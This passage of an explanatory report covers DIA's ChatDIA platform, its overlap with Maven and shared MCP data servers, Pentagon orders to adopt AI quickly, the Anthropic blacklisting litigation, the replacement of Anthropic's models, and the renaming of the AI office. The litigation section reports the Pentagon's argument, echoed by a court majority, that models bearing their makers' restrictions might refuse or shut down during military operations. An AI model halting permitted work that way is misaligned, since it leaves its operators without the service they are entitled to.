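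DIA could avoid much of this by sharing its MCP servers across the Pentagon. If Maven can act as an MCP host, it could query the equipment database through the same server as ChatDIA. Both systems would report six launchers on Monday afternoon, and DIA would check permissions in one place. DIA would keep control of its data, and ChatDIA would be just one way to access that data.

DIA has a much stronger case for building its own data connections than for building its own version of everything else. Whichever system analysts use, someone at DIA has to explain what the column EQ_CT2 means. For the rest, DIA could test 50 real questions from analysts in both Maven and its own system, using the same data. If Maven answered 45 of them equally well, with sources, DIA should probably build only what the other five need.

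The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a task force that looks for duplicated AI tools. DIA doesn't appear to have reported anything similar. The hub of its Digital Modernization Accelerator would be an obvious place for such a task force, since the hub is supposed to test tools from different offices and share the ones that work. But the task force would have to look beyond DIA's own offices to find the overlap with Maven.

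### Orders to move fast

The administration has given agencies two major orders in 2026 to adopt AI quickly. Moving quickly can make duplication worse, because an office can often build its own tool sooner than it can agree with another office on a shared one.

The first was the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released in January. It underpins the central AI office's work, AFCEA reports, and it led to Malpass's job, which is to connect the Pentagon's AI work with the intelligence agencies. He said that when those agencies automate their reporting, the military units that receive the reports have to invest as well. A DIA update on the brigade every ten minutes would help little if the command could read only one a day.

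Hegseth also directed the department in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned article. DIA is part of the Pentagon, so the requirement should cover its AI contracts too. It limits the restrictions a supplier can impose, but DIA can still set rules for its own staff. For example, Kinney could insist that a person approve every strike, but the model's supplier could not make that a condition of sale.

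The second order, the June White House memorandum, told intelligence agencies to buy AI faster and work more with commercial companies. DIA has to follow both orders, but no public account ties the sprint to a requirement in either. Using Maven could equally meet the instruction to buy more commercial AI.

### The break with Anthropic

Until 2026 the Pentagon relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for classified work, including in Maven. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny.

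The next day President Trump told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Amodei read the formal designation in March as narrower, saying firms could keep using Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon, DW reports.

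OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms and then, after objections inside and outside the company, added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

The Pentagon argues that it must be able to use software for any lawful purpose, and that a model with its maker's restrictions built in might fail during an operation. Anthropic argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that the government punished it for saying so.

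Courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

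Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors," according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have decided by 5 December.

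Meanwhile the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic's models. Its chief information officer had ordered the company's products removed within 180 days of 6 March, or by 2 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, that Maven had switched "months ago," and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

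BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, attributes the delay in removing Claude to its presence in several systems. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also said that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change hadn't disrupted operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026).

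The three accounts agree that Claude is gone, and they are probably right. It is less certain how well the replacements work. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company sells Maven. In their reported remarks, neither man cited a test that compares the models on the same questions.

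Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model. Whatever one thinks of the dispute, that supports Kinney's case for a gateway that lets DIA swap models. The removal took about seven months, even with a direct order from the top, which suggests that a model is hard to replace once engineers have built it into many systems. This is a reason to put several models behind one gateway, but not a reason for every agency to have its own.

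### Does the break affect ChatDIA or MCP?

DIA doesn't appear to have named the models behind ChatDIA. The removal order covered the whole department, so if the October reports are right, ChatDIA doesn't run on Claude now. It's unclear from those reports whether it ever did. If it did, DIA had to replace the model shortly before or during the sprint, but no public report describes this. OpenAI has a deal with the Pentagon for classified networks, but that doesn't mean DIA uses its models.

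DIA's inspector general or Congress could ask which models ChatDIA has used and when DIA switched models. The answer would help them judge the platform, because a team that had to replace its main model in August would have had less time for other work.

The break doesn't seem to affect MCP. Anthropic created the standard but gave it to a foundation in December 2025, about three months before the order to remove Anthropic's products. No published account of the dispute mentions it affecting MCP. Kinney discussed DIA's MCP work openly at two conferences in August, more than five months after the order, so DIA evidently saw no conflict.

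### A new name and less public information

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official correspondence, reports, websites and job titles. The Pentagon renamed its AI office to match, and Newsroom America lists the announcement under 13 November. The new name doesn't mean the office has built a superintelligence, which researchers usually define as a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. The change doesn't affect existing AI law, and Stanley said the office's programs would continue without interruption.

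The leadership page on the office's website now names only Stanley and Mapes, though earlier versions listed other officials. Vincent reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who directs Maven. An anonymous source said that Col. Molly Solsbury no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty.

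Savan Kong, the department's first chief experience officer and now head of an AI startup, called reorganizing "normal" but said "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." A former military official warned that secrecy about AI raises the risk of misuse. The Pentagon may restore some of the information as it finishes the new website, and a hostile intelligence service could find a list of senior AI staff useful. But the office had published such names before, and Maven is the system DIA's platform most resembles. If both are preparing the same aging databases for AI, Congress would need to know who is responsible for each before it could ask them why the work overlaps.
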